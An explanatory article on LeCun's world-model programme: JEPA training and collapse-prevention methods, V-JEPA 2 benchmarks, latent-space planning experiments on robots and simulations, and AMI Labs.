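The top level predicts a few coarse states, such as being at the airport and being in Paris, and searches for a sequence that reduces the distance to Paris to zero. Its "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet. The middle level takes "be at the airport" as its objective and searches for actions that reduce the predicted distance to the airport. It passes "be in the street" to the bottom level in the same way, and the bottom level produces movements. Only the next minute needs a detailed plan, because the agent can decide how to get out of the taxi when it arrives.

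Planning strictly from the top down can go wrong. If the top level chooses an airport without information about the roads, the road to it may be closed, leaving the middle level with no good way of getting there. LeCun notes that optimising all the levels together would be better, because the choice of airport would then depend on the state of the roads, but he does not work out how to do this.

### What the paper leaves open

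The Paris plan looks tidy partly because a person wrote the steps. A robot's recordings contain motor commands, but no entry marked "get to the airport". LeCun thinks the system should learn such abstract actions for itself, but he gives no procedure for learning useful ones.

The configurator is even less developed, and LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the design. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and set up the agent for each in turn, but he leaves open how it could learn this. The upper levels of the hierarchical JEPA also produce subgoals, and he doesn't specify how the two would share the work. This is a serious gap, since an agent that can't find its own subgoals needs a person to divide every long task.

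He also lists more basic questions that were open in 2022, such as whether anyone could train a hierarchical JEPA from video at all and which way of limiting the latent variable would work best. The paper also doesn't establish how much an agent can learn by watching and how much it has to learn by acting, and the promised reduction in interaction depends on this.

Researchers have since built and tested parts of the design, mainly encoders, world models and planners that search over actions. In his Brown lecture, LeCun still described the complete architecture as a "long-term vision".

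### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He then co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris, where he is executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

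AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion of funding on 10 March 2026. Its *Official launch* (2026) lists Cathay Innovation and Bezos Expeditions among the five lead investors, and NVIDIA and Toyota Ventures among the other backers. The company says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. The first three goals closely follow the 2022 paper.

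AMI's public output so far is research. Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. LeCun's April lecture included planning results from LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model described in a March paper. Tech Times reports that preprints from his circle in late May included a proof about the JEPA training target, but also a finding that current models are brittle.

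*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study on 29 October claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if the claim holds up, that picture is only one part of the 2022 design, and an agent would still have to plan with it.

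## How can a model learn by predicting its own representations?

LeCun's design needs an encoder that keeps the useful parts of a scene and drops the rest. A JEPA learns one by hiding part of its input and predicting the embedding of the hidden part. Because the system's own encoder also produces the target embeddings, it can reach zero prediction error by giving every input the same embedding. Much of the research on JEPAs has gone into preventing this.

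### One training step

Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 is the largest JEPA described here. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it mostly on clips of 16 frames, each 256 by 256 pixels. One training step works like this:

1. The software cuts the clip into blocks that are two frames deep and 16 pixels square, 2,048 in all, and removes some of them.
2. The encoder turns the remaining blocks into embeddings. In the largest model, each embedding has 1,408 numbers.
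3. The predictor takes these embeddings, together with the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates the missing embeddings.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip. Its embeddings of the hidden blocks are the correct answers.
5. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce it.

The error, or loss, is the total absolute difference between the predicted and target numbers:

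loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, Δ marks the missing positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the target encoder. If the predictor returns (0.5, −1.0) and the target is (0.7, −0.8), the loss is 0.4. sg stands for "stop gradient", which means the software treats the target as fixed when it computes the weight updates.

Researchers usually test the encoder by freezing it and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict labels from its embeddings. If a simple probe does well, the embeddings must contain the relevant information in an accessible form.

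### Zero error and zero information

Suppose an encoder represents a ball's position as one number, from −1 at the left edge of the frame to 1 at the right, and the predictor is typically wrong by 0.1. If the encoder instead outputs 0 for every frame, the predictor can reach zero error by always outputting 0. This lowers the loss, but no probe could recover the ball's position from the encoder's output.

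Training can also reach this state gradually, since halving every embedding halves the error. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary in only a few directions. For example, an embedding of 64 numbers might contain only three numbers' worth of information.

A network that rebuilds pixels doesn't have this problem, because its target is the image itself, which the network can't change. A JEPA needs some other way to keep its embeddings informative.

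### Pushing unrelated inputs apart

One remedy is contrastive training, which pushes the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart. The network that learned words from Sam's head camera was trained this way.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, use a version that is easy to check by hand. Let p be the predicted embedding, s⁺ the true one and s′ the embedding of an unrelated frame, all with a length of 1:

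loss = ‖p − s⁺‖² + (p · s′)²

An encoder that gives every frame the same embedding makes the first term 0 but the second term 1. Both terms are 0 only if the prediction is correct and the unrelated frame's embedding is perpendicular to it.

The disadvantage is the large number of comparisons. A batch (the group of examples in one training step) of 256 images contains 32,640 pairs, and doubling the batch size roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

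### A target that moves slowly

I-JEPA, a 2023 model for images, and its video successors V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 rely on the target encoder and the blocked gradient instead of unrelated pairs. After each training step, every weight in the target encoder moves a small fraction of the way towards the corresponding weight in the main encoder. If the fraction is 0.001 and a weight in the main encoder changes from 2 to 3, the target encoder's copy moves from 2 to only 2.001.

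A toy encoder with one weight, w, shows the effect of blocking the gradient. It multiplies a block's brightness by w, which starts at 1. The visible block has brightness 1, the hidden block has brightness 2, and there is no predictor yet. Without blocking, the squared error is (w − 2w)² = w², so every step moves w towards 0 and the encoder collapses. With blocking, the target stays at 2 during the first step, so the error is (w − 2)² and w increases.

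Blocking alone doesn't always prevent collapse, though. If the visible block has brightness 2 and the hidden one has brightness 1, the blocked version also shrinks w, the target shrinks with it, and the encoder still collapses. A predictor can prevent this if it learns to halve its input before w has changed much, because the error then disappears and w stops shrinking.

An encoder that always outputs zero still has a perfect loss under this scheme, but training usually doesn't produce one. Balestriero and LeCun report that removing the predictor and the target encoder from earlier methods leaves an encoder whose probes score at chance. They also find that the loss of recent JEPAs is a poor indicator of embedding quality and may not fall steadily, so researchers need labelled tests to know whether training is working.

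### Penalising low variance

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, penalises collapse directly. It takes two altered versions, or views, of every image in a batch and computes their embeddings, Z and Z′. The loss has three parts:

L = λ·S(Z, Z′) + μ·[V(Z) + V(Z′)] + ν·[C(Z) + C(Z′)]

- S is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views of the same image.
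- V = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ), where d is the number of numbers in an embedding and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number across the batch.
- C = (1/d) Σ (covᵢⱼ)², summed over all pairs of different numbers i and j, where covᵢⱼ is their covariance, a measure of how closely they rise and fall together.

The weights λ, μ and ν set how much each term counts. For the encoder that always outputs zero, every σⱼ is 0, so V takes its maximum value of 1. An encoder that outputs two numbers could bring V to 0 even if the second were a copy of the first. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their covariance is also 1, so C = ½(1 + 1) = 1.

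V and C can both be 0 even when the embeddings are poor. For example, the first number in each embedding could be a random draw from a standard bell curve, and the second could be the same number with its sign flipped at random half the time. Plotted, these embeddings form an X. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is 0, so V and C are both 0. But the second number always has the same size as the first, so the only new information it adds is its sign.

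### Testing one direction at a time

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, controls the whole shape of the embeddings' distribution. Its penalty, SIGReg, pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which each number in an embedding follows a standard bell curve independently of the others.

Comparing two clouds in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg uses projections. It picks a random direction a and reduces each embedding z to one number, a · z. It then checks whether these numbers follow a standard bell curve, and averages the result over many directions. The check compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by averaging waves of every frequency t:

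φ̂ₐ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t a·zₙ)

SIGReg = average over a of N ∫ |φ̂ₐ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

N is the batch size, e^(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of a standard bell curve, and w(t) gives less weight to high frequencies. The full loss has a single adjustable weight, for which Balestriero and LeCun recommend 0.05:

L = (1 − λ)·(prediction error) + λ·SIGReg

LeJEPA's prediction error is the average squared distance from each view's embedding to the mean embedding of the image's larger views. The method needs no target encoder, blocked gradient or separate predictor.

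With the weighting in the published code, a batch of 256 zero embeddings would score about 105 in every direction, while 256 draws from the Gaussian would score about 1 on average. SIGReg also detects the X. Along a diagonal, half of its embeddings project to exactly 0 and the others spread out more widely, so the variance is still 1, but the score is about 14.

One-dimensional tests are enough because the projections of a distribution in all directions determine it completely (the Cramér–Wold theorem). The characteristic function of the full cloud takes a vector as input, and its value at the vector t·a depends only on the projections a · z. Every vector can be written as t·a, so the projections together determine the whole function. A CT scanner uses the same mathematics to reconstruct a slice of the body from X-rays taken at many angles.

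No computer can test every direction, so SIGReg draws new ones at each step. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 fresh directions per step can work better than thousands of fixed ones. A probe on their large image model reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The training loss also closely tracked the probes' accuracy. Their most relevant result for sample efficiency is that encoders trained only on a small collection of galaxy images did better than much larger models trained on ordinary photographs, even with one labelled example per category.

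They argue that a Gaussian is the best target when the later task is unknown, because it minimises the worst-case error. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that real tasks aren't the worst case. They also found that SIGReg can miss dimensional collapse. They searched for batches of 256 embeddings that varied in only 32 of 64 dimensions but had a low SIGReg score, and 90% of these batches passed as Gaussian. Using more directions didn't help, because the batches had too few embeddings. With 1,024 embeddings, the test detected batches that varied in 48 of the 64 dimensions.

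Das and Chaudhari constructed these batches deliberately, so the batches don't show that LeJEPA normally loses half its dimensions. But they did find that real LeJEPA embeddings use far fewer dimensions than a round Gaussian would. Ambiguous images tend to get shorter embeddings, which reduces the prediction error but conflicts with the Gaussian target. Their replacement, PolarReg, constrains the lengths and directions of embeddings separately and lets the two depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and finished 1.8 percentage points higher. Needing fewer passes saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of images needed.

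### A million hours of video

V-JEPA 2 shows how far the older remedy, a slowly moving target, can go with enough data. Assran and colleagues assembled over a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, along with a million photographs. They started with an encoder of 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) that averaged 84.2% on six recognition tests, then made four changes:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
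|---|---|
| 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 |
| 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 |
| longer clips at higher resolution | 0.7 |

The final average was 88.2%. The gains are small partly because the starting score was already high, but using eleven times more video to gain one point is inefficient.

V-JEPA 2 is particularly good at motion. Something-Something v2 tests whether a model can recognize simple actions people do with objects, which often can't be identified from a single frame. V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, compared with 69.7% for InternVideo2, a video model of similar size trained partly with text. Epic-Kitchens-100 tests whether a model can use video of someone cooking to predict what the person will do one second later. V-JEPA 2's top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over action types. The previous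 best was 27.6%, from a model with eight times as many parameters. Accuracy falls for predictions further ahead.

These results required labels as well as video. Each probe learned from the labelled training set for its task, which for Something-Something v2 is about 168,000 clips. The researchers also included those clips, without labels, in the pretraining data, and selected YouTube scenes that resembled several of the test collections, including Epic-Kitchens. The encoder had therefore trained on video similar to the test videos, though not on the test videos themselves.

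V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, which would take a person 250 years to watch at 4,000 waking hours a year. Sam's network learned from 61 hours. V-JEPA 2 is therefore no evidence that machines can learn from as little experience as a child has. Any claim that it is efficient has to rest on how little additional data it needs after this training. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version for robot arms, used less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

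### Why not predict the pixels?

Assran and colleagues repeat LeCun's objection that a pixel predictor has to account for unpredictable detail, such as the leaves on a tree. Suppose leaves fill 5,000 pixels of a frame and even the best prediction leaves a squared error of 0.04 in each. Those errors total 200, and training can't reduce them. Predicting a 20-pixel ball in the wrong place adds at most 40. A pixel predictor can still learn where the ball goes, but the leaves add a lot of noise to its training signal and will take up much of its capacity.

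Test scores are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. VideoMAEv2, a model of similar size that learns by filling in missing pixels, scored 56.1% on Something-Something v2. That result comes from another paper, with different training data and possibly a different probe, so the prediction method may explain only part of the gap.

Cui and colleagues analyse the choice mathematically. The problem can be pictured as a large table of how often each observation follows another after a given action. An encoder that outputs k numbers can reproduce only the k strongest patterns in the table. Increasing k reduces what the encoder misses, but the system must then estimate more from the same data. Predicting raw input is the extreme case, in which the encoder leaves the observation unchanged and so misses nothing, but the error from limited data is largest.

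This suggests that embeddings help most when data are scarce and that pixel prediction could catch up as data grow. But the theory gives only an upper limit on how badly a planner will do, and for plans of several steps it assumes a fully deterministic world, in which even the leaves would be predictable. In the experiments, predicting embeddings held up better when observations contained unpredictable parts.

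The main objection is that an encoder may throw away something a later task needs. A channel's logo in the corner of a video is easy to predict but useless, while a pedestrian about to turn is important but hard to predict. In 2022, Vlad Sobal, LeCun and others found that JEPAs tend to concentrate on slow, unchanging features. Methods for preventing collapse don't solve this, because they require the embeddings to vary without specifying what should make them vary.

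An encoder can be strong on one task and weak on another. DINOv2, which learned from photographs, scores 86.1% on ImageNet, slightly above V-JEPA 2's 85.1%. On Something-Something v2, it scores 50.7%, 27 points below V-JEPA 2. Predicting pixels would preserve more detail, but a pixel predictor could also miss a small, important object because the object contributes few pixels to the loss.

### When an encoder finds the true variables

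*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a LeJEPA encoder keeps all the information about the variables that generate its input images. In the paper's setup, an unknown process turns a few true variables, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints, into an image. The encoder receives only images, in related pairs such as two nearby frames of a video.

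For the proof, each variable must follow a standard bell curve and be independent of the others. In the second image of a pair, its value is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the images are. Suppose the embeddings have exactly the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg aims for, and the average distance between paired embeddings is as small as it can be. The embedding is then the list of true variables, except that the whole space may be rotated or reflected.

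Distorting a variable makes it less predictable. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between the two images is 0.9 for a variable, 0.9² = 0.81 for its square, and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the purely cubic part of a distortion. Any nonlinear component therefore increases the distance between paired embeddings, so an encoder that uses the undistorted variables has the lowest loss. Rotating the space doesn't change distances, so a planner that tries to get closer to a goal will choose the same actions as if it knew the true variables.

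Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee this result. With other distributions, the encoder may stretch some parts of a variable's range and squeeze others. Nobody can tell from images alone whether the true variables of a natural scene are Gaussian. A third theorem shows that small failures to meet the two training objectives cause only small errors.

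The data must also cover the possible states evenly. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from the Gaussian model, a linear formula recovered them from the embeddings with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When they used recordings of an arm controlled by a reinforcement-learning policy, the joint angles explained at most half of the variation in the embeddings. Recovering the angles from the embeddings worked better, with an R² of about 0.8 for each joint at the best spacing between frames, but the second joint was undetectable with adjacent frames. The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the test can't show which mattered most.

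Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. This makes sample efficiency harder to achieve, because most recordings of people and robots show them pursuing goals. Moving a real robot at random through all its possible positions would take a lot of interaction and probably break things. The theorem also covers only the encoder, so an agent still has to learn what its actions do.

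### A still frame has no speed

The theorem assumes that the variables are visible in the image, but a single image doesn't show speed. A photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing looks the same whether the pendulum is moving left or right. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) turns this observation into a short proof about JEPA world models that encode one frame at a time. If the image has no motion blur and depends only on where things are, its embedding can't contain more information about speed than the positions do, even with a larger encoder or longer training.

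Zhang and colleagues then tested the released versions of LeWorldModel, the JEPA world model from March 2026, on four simulated tasks. Linear probes recovered positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but did no better than chance on speed. Giving the probes embeddings from three consecutive frames didn't help. The proof doesn't predict this, since speed can be calculated from successive positions. One possible reason is that an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 22% of the standard deviation in position, which may be larger than the movement between frames. In the block-pushing task, strong damping also removes most of the momentum, so speed has little effect.

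A predictor that sees only one frame of the pendulum can at best average the left and right swings. Adding a few earlier frames helps. In the pendulum test, a version with three frames separated the two swings about as well as the true physics did. A planner whose goal is a single photograph has a further problem, because the image doesn't show whether the pendulum should stop there or swing through.

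The proposed fix adds a second embedding, computed from the differences between the embeddings of successive frames. In a task that required stopping a pendulum at a goal, the fix brought the pendulum 55% closer on average than a model with no memory did. But a predictor with a recurrent memory succeeded more often than the fix in two of three simple simulations. On LeWorldModel's own block-pushing task, the fix didn't improve planning.

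V-JEPA 2 is less exposed to this problem in pretraining because each block spans two frames. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes every frame separately, so the proof applies to its embeddings. In its experiments, the robot arm finished each movement before starting the next, so speed mattered much less than it would for catching a ball.

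## How does an agent plan with such a model?

An embedding doesn't tell an agent what to do. To plan, the agent also needs a predictor that takes actions as input, a goal and a way of searching. In most of the systems below, the goal is a picture of the finished task. The agent passes the present frame and the goal picture through the same encoder, so that it can compare them in one latent space, and then repeats this loop:

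1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict the embedding at the end of each sequence.
3. Score each sequence by the distance between that prediction and the goal's embedding.
4. Improve the best sequences over several rounds, carry out the first action or first few, look again and start over.

This is the model predictive control of LeCun's Mode-2, with the distance to the goal as the cost:

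cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z_g‖

Here z is the current embedding, z_g is the goal's embedding, and P gives the predicted embedding after T actions. The formula contains no reward, so the same model can be used to plan for any goal given as an image.

### Two rounds of the cross-entropy method

Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method, which samples actions at random, keeps the best few and samples again near them. Suppose a cart stands at position 0 on a rail and its goal is at 4. Each action moves the cart by that distance, and the world model predicts this perfectly. The planner tries five actions in each round and keeps two:

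| Round | Actions tried | Predicted distance from the goal | Kept | New centre and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3 | 2.1, 1.8, 1.4, 1.1, 0.7 | 2.9 and 3.3 | 3.1 and 0.2 |

The planner draws the next five actions from a bell curve whose centre is the mean of the two kept actions and whose spread is their standard deviation. In a plan of several steps, each action has its own centre and spread. The method needs only scores, so, unlike the gradient search in the braking example, it still works when a small change in an action has an abrupt effect.

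With so few samples, the spread shrinks too fast. If later rounds followed the average, this search would settle at about 3.35 and never reach 4. Real planners use many more samples, such as 300 sequences a round with the best 30 kept. Replanning also helps, because once the cart has moved to 3.35, the agent begins a new search with a wide spread to cover the remaining 0.65.

### A robot arm in two unfamiliar labs

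Assran and colleagues tested this kind of planning on real robots. To build V-JEPA 2-AC, they froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on top of it. The training data came from DROID, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. The researchers used about 23,000 of these recordings, including failed attempts, totalling under 62 hours. They call this video unlabelled because they ignored any information about the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded. But each frame came with seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the change in these numbers between frames served as the action.

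The predictor learned to estimate the next frame's embedding, a quarter of a second ahead, from the true embeddings so far. It also learned to predict two steps ahead using its own first prediction as input, as a rollout requires.

The researchers then ran the model zero-shot in two labs that don't appear in DROID, without collecting any data there. They ran 10 trials per task in each lab, and the table gives the average across the two labs. The other system, Octo, is a policy that imitates recorded actions without search.

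| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it further on all of DROID. V-JEPA 2-AC did better with far less robot data, but it used more pretraining and computation: its encoder had trained on a million hours of other video, and its planner needed 16 seconds to choose each action.

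The percentages are rough. A score of 65% is 13 successes in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 85%. The small number of trials may explain why the arm had a higher success rate at placing a cup than at just grasping one. The box was harder to grasp than the cup because the gripper had to open wide enough to fit around it, whereas it could grip the cup's rim with one finger inside.

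In one of the labs, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator from NVIDIA that they had trained further on DROID. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose an action on one graphics processor, with 80 samples in each of 10 rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 samples a round, so it evaluated each imagined future about 150 times faster. A pick-and-place run allows 18 actions, which would take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos reached a position in 80% of trials and matched V-JEPA 2-AC on grasping the box, at 20%, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. It might have done better with as many samples as V-JEPA 2-AC. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that planning with embeddings takes less computation.

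Both planners in that comparison looked only one action ahead, and an action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. Such a planner can't pick up and place an object given only a picture of the final scene, because the arm has to fetch the object first. The researchers therefore supplied two more pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner took 4 actions toward the first picture, 10 toward the second and 4 toward the final scene. In effect, the researchers had divided the task into subgoals, which LeCun wants a machine to do for itself.

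The researchers also chose the camera's position by hand, trying several before they found one that worked for all the experiments. The model isn't told where the camera is, so it has to infer from the image which way a command will move the gripper, often without the robot's base in view. "Zero-shot" is accurate for the model's weights, but the set-up needed some adjustment in the new labs.

Frequent replanning made up for some errors. In one reaching test, the correct move was 10 cm, but the predicted cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. The arm could then move again, and it ended within 4 cm of its target in all three reaching tests shown.

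### Planning in under a second

Sixteen seconds per action is still too slow for most robot tasks. LeWorldModel, the JEPA whose embeddings failed the speed probes, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained it on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor learn together from recorded images and actions by minimizing a prediction error and the SIGReg penalty, which discourages collapse.

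The LeWorldModel paper compares its model with DINO-WM, a 2024 model by Gaoyue Zhou, LeCun and others that freezes the pretrained DINOv2 image encoder and learns only a predictor. DINO-WM keeps a separate embedding for each patch of the image, while LeWorldModel reduces the whole frame to a single embedding of 192 numbers. Because it has about 200 times fewer embeddings to process, LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster and finishes a plan in under a second.

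In control tests, it did better than DINO-WM on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. It did worse on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks, where a dot moves between two rooms. This may be because SIGReg spreads the embeddings over 192 dimensions, when two numbers are enough to describe the dot's position.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the comparison on a shared test platform released in May. LeWorldModel scored 94% on Push-T and DINO-WM scored 92%, a difference of one trial in 50. LeWorldModel's lead was clearer in the original paper when both models had the same amount of computation. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, DINO-WM led 86% to 72%. A policy that only imitated recorded actions, with no world model, scored 75% on Push-T and 84% on the cube task, so planning isn't always better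 than imitation.

LeWorldModel is computationally efficient but not especially sample-efficient. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) reports that the Push-T dataset contains 2.3 million frames from 18,000 expert demonstrations. The test problems are also short. Each takes its start and goal from points 25 steps apart in the same recording and gives the agent 50 steps to reach the goal.

### Why longer plans fail

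Even small prediction errors add up over a rollout. Suppose a model adds 1 mm of error to a block's predicted position at every step, and the existing error also grows by 20% a step because a misplaced block responds differently to a push. The total error is about 7 mm after 5 steps and 190 mm after 20.

The number of possible plans grows even faster. With only 5 choices at each step, there are 3,125 plans of 5 steps and almost 10 million of 10 steps. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated about 500 one-step futures a second. At that rate, checking all the 10-step plans would take over five hours, even if longer futures took no more time to evaluate. The cross-entropy method avoids checking them all, but it can find a good plan only if some of its random samples come close to it.

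A more thorough search is also more likely to find plans whose results the model overestimates, a problem called model exploitation. The planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, which may look good only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 1,000 plans would all leave a block 10 cm from its goal, and the model's estimates of that distance have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to end about 3.5 cm from the goal, compared with about 7 cm if the planner considered only 10 plans. In both cases the block would still end 10 cm away. The problem is worst for actions unlike those in the training data, where the model's errors are largest.

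Maes and colleagues probably saw this happen in *stable-worldmodel* with TD-MPC2, an older agent that learns a policy and values along with its model. Trained on fixed recordings, it scored 12% on Push-T and 4% on the cube task. Its proposed actions led to states increasingly unlike the training data, and they suspect that these actions caused the predictor to make wrong predictions. The same program performed well on other tasks when it could act while learning. An agent that tries an overrated action can see that it fails and correct the model, but this takes extra interaction.

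A simpler precaution is to keep plans close to familiar behaviour. The 13 cm limit on V-JEPA 2-AC's movements served this purpose, since larger movements were rare in its training data.

### Starting from a good guess

LeCun suggested in 2022 that a policy could supply the planner with a promising first plan. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) includes such a policy in a model with about 17 million parameters, which learns its encoder, predictor and policy together. The policy turns random noise into a short sequence of actions like those in the recordings. Different noise produces different sequences, so if a wall has two doors, some sequences lead through each door.

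The policy proposes some actions, the world model predicts the state after the first five of them, and the policy continues from there until the plan is complete. The planner then adjusts many such plans, using gradient descent to reduce the distance to the goal. A small penalty discourages large changes to the policy's proposals, which should also make the planner less likely to exploit errors in the world model.

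Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of trials, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel using the cross-entropy method. LeWAM also planned 32 times faster. Better proposals helped with longer plans too. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal 100 steps away on four of the tasks, LeWAM's success rate was only 46.2%, but LeWorldModel's was 10.9%.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the policy rather than the search. Without planning, the policy averaged 86.7% across four tasks. On Push-T, planning added 14.7 percentage points. In the tests on a physical robot, Fu and colleagues ran only the policy, so the results don't measure how well LeWAM plans in the real world. The policy succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger robot model.

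### Planning in skills instead of movements

Another way to shorten a plan is to make each action longer, as in LeCun's hierarchy. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated blocks. They trained a policy on demonstrations of complete skills, such as moving one block on top of another. Carrying out a skill takes 256 motor commands, but their world model predicts its result in one step. A six-skill task therefore takes 1,536 commands but only six predictions.

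The planner needs some way to specify a skill. With hand-written labels that named the skill, the object and the target, it succeeded in over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills. In another version, a network learned its own code for which object moves and where it goes. The learned code worked as well as the labels on single-skill tasks, but on tasks of two to five skills its success rate was half to three quarters as high.

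Much of the labels' advantage came from the accompanying rules, which limited the planner to skills that were possible at each point. For example, a block can't be moved while another is on top of it. On tasks needing seven to 14 skills, success fell even with labels. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues attribute this to the search failing to find good sequences, not to bad predictions by the world model.

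This is good evidence that planning over larger steps works, but it doesn't test the hardest part of LeCun's proposal, which is learning what the steps should be. People had already cut the demonstrations into skills, and the model received the position of every object instead of an image.

### When the distance to the goal is misleading

Even with perfect predictions, a planner can get stuck if the distance between embeddings is a poor measure of how far the agent has to travel. Suppose an agent stands 1 metre to the left of a wall, its goal is 1 metre to the right, and the only door is 3 metres along the wall. The goal is 2 metres away in a straight line at the start but 3.2 metres away at the door, so the correct route first takes the agent farther from the goal. A planner that doesn't predict far enough ahead to get past the door will keep the agent by the wall. If embeddings reflect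 position on the floor, the same problem occurs in latent space.

*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou et al., 2026) trains an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings roughly reflects the number of steps between the two states. The method gives a penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the goal and learns the total from recorded movements, much as the maze learner passed values back along its corridors. The agent's position by the wall should then be far from the goal in latent space, and the doorway should be closer.

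In two versions of a task with a wall and a door, the best variant succeeded 71% and 96% of the time, compared with 55% and 89% for a standard JEPA trained to predict and avoid collapse. In mazes with layouts not seen in training, success rose from 54% to 63%, or about seven more mazes out of 80.

Distance estimates remain inaccurate for states that are far apart because few training examples cover such pairs. Destrade and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of latent spaces might help. The method also worked less well when they trained the encoder on distance and prediction together, and it gives biased estimates when the same action can have different results.

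### A change of colour

The most worrying results come from small changes in appearance. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes et al.) tests LeWorldModel on Push-T, changing one feature at a time. Taking the starts and goals from recordings of random movement instead of expert demonstrations reduced its success rate from 94% to 50.8%. With those starts and goals, changing the agent's colour reduced success to 12%, and changing the background colour instead reduced it to 6%, although neither colour affects how the block moves.

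PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns from pixels, fell from 50.8% to 8% and 6%. DINO-WM fell only to 18% and 10%, but it had started at 20%, so its pretrained encoder offered little protection. LeWorldModel still worked well on green backgrounds and on those close to the original white, but badly on red, blue and purple. The target marker in Push-T is green, so the model's training images already included that colour. LeWorldModel had apparently learned to depend on particular contrasts between objects and background.

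Prediction error was a poor indicator of whether a plan would fail. Maes and colleagues examined 256 plans in each of four conditions, from familiar demonstrations to scenes with every feature changed. Errors were larger in the unfamiliar conditions, but within each condition the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

One possible reason is that a planner only needs the model to rank plans correctly. Suppose two plans would end 2 cm and 6 cm from the goal. A model that predicts 7 cm and 11 cm is off by 5 cm both times but ranks the better plan first. A model that predicts 5 cm and 4 cm has smaller errors but ranks the worse plan first. Researchers therefore have to plan with a world model to find out whether it is good enough for planning.

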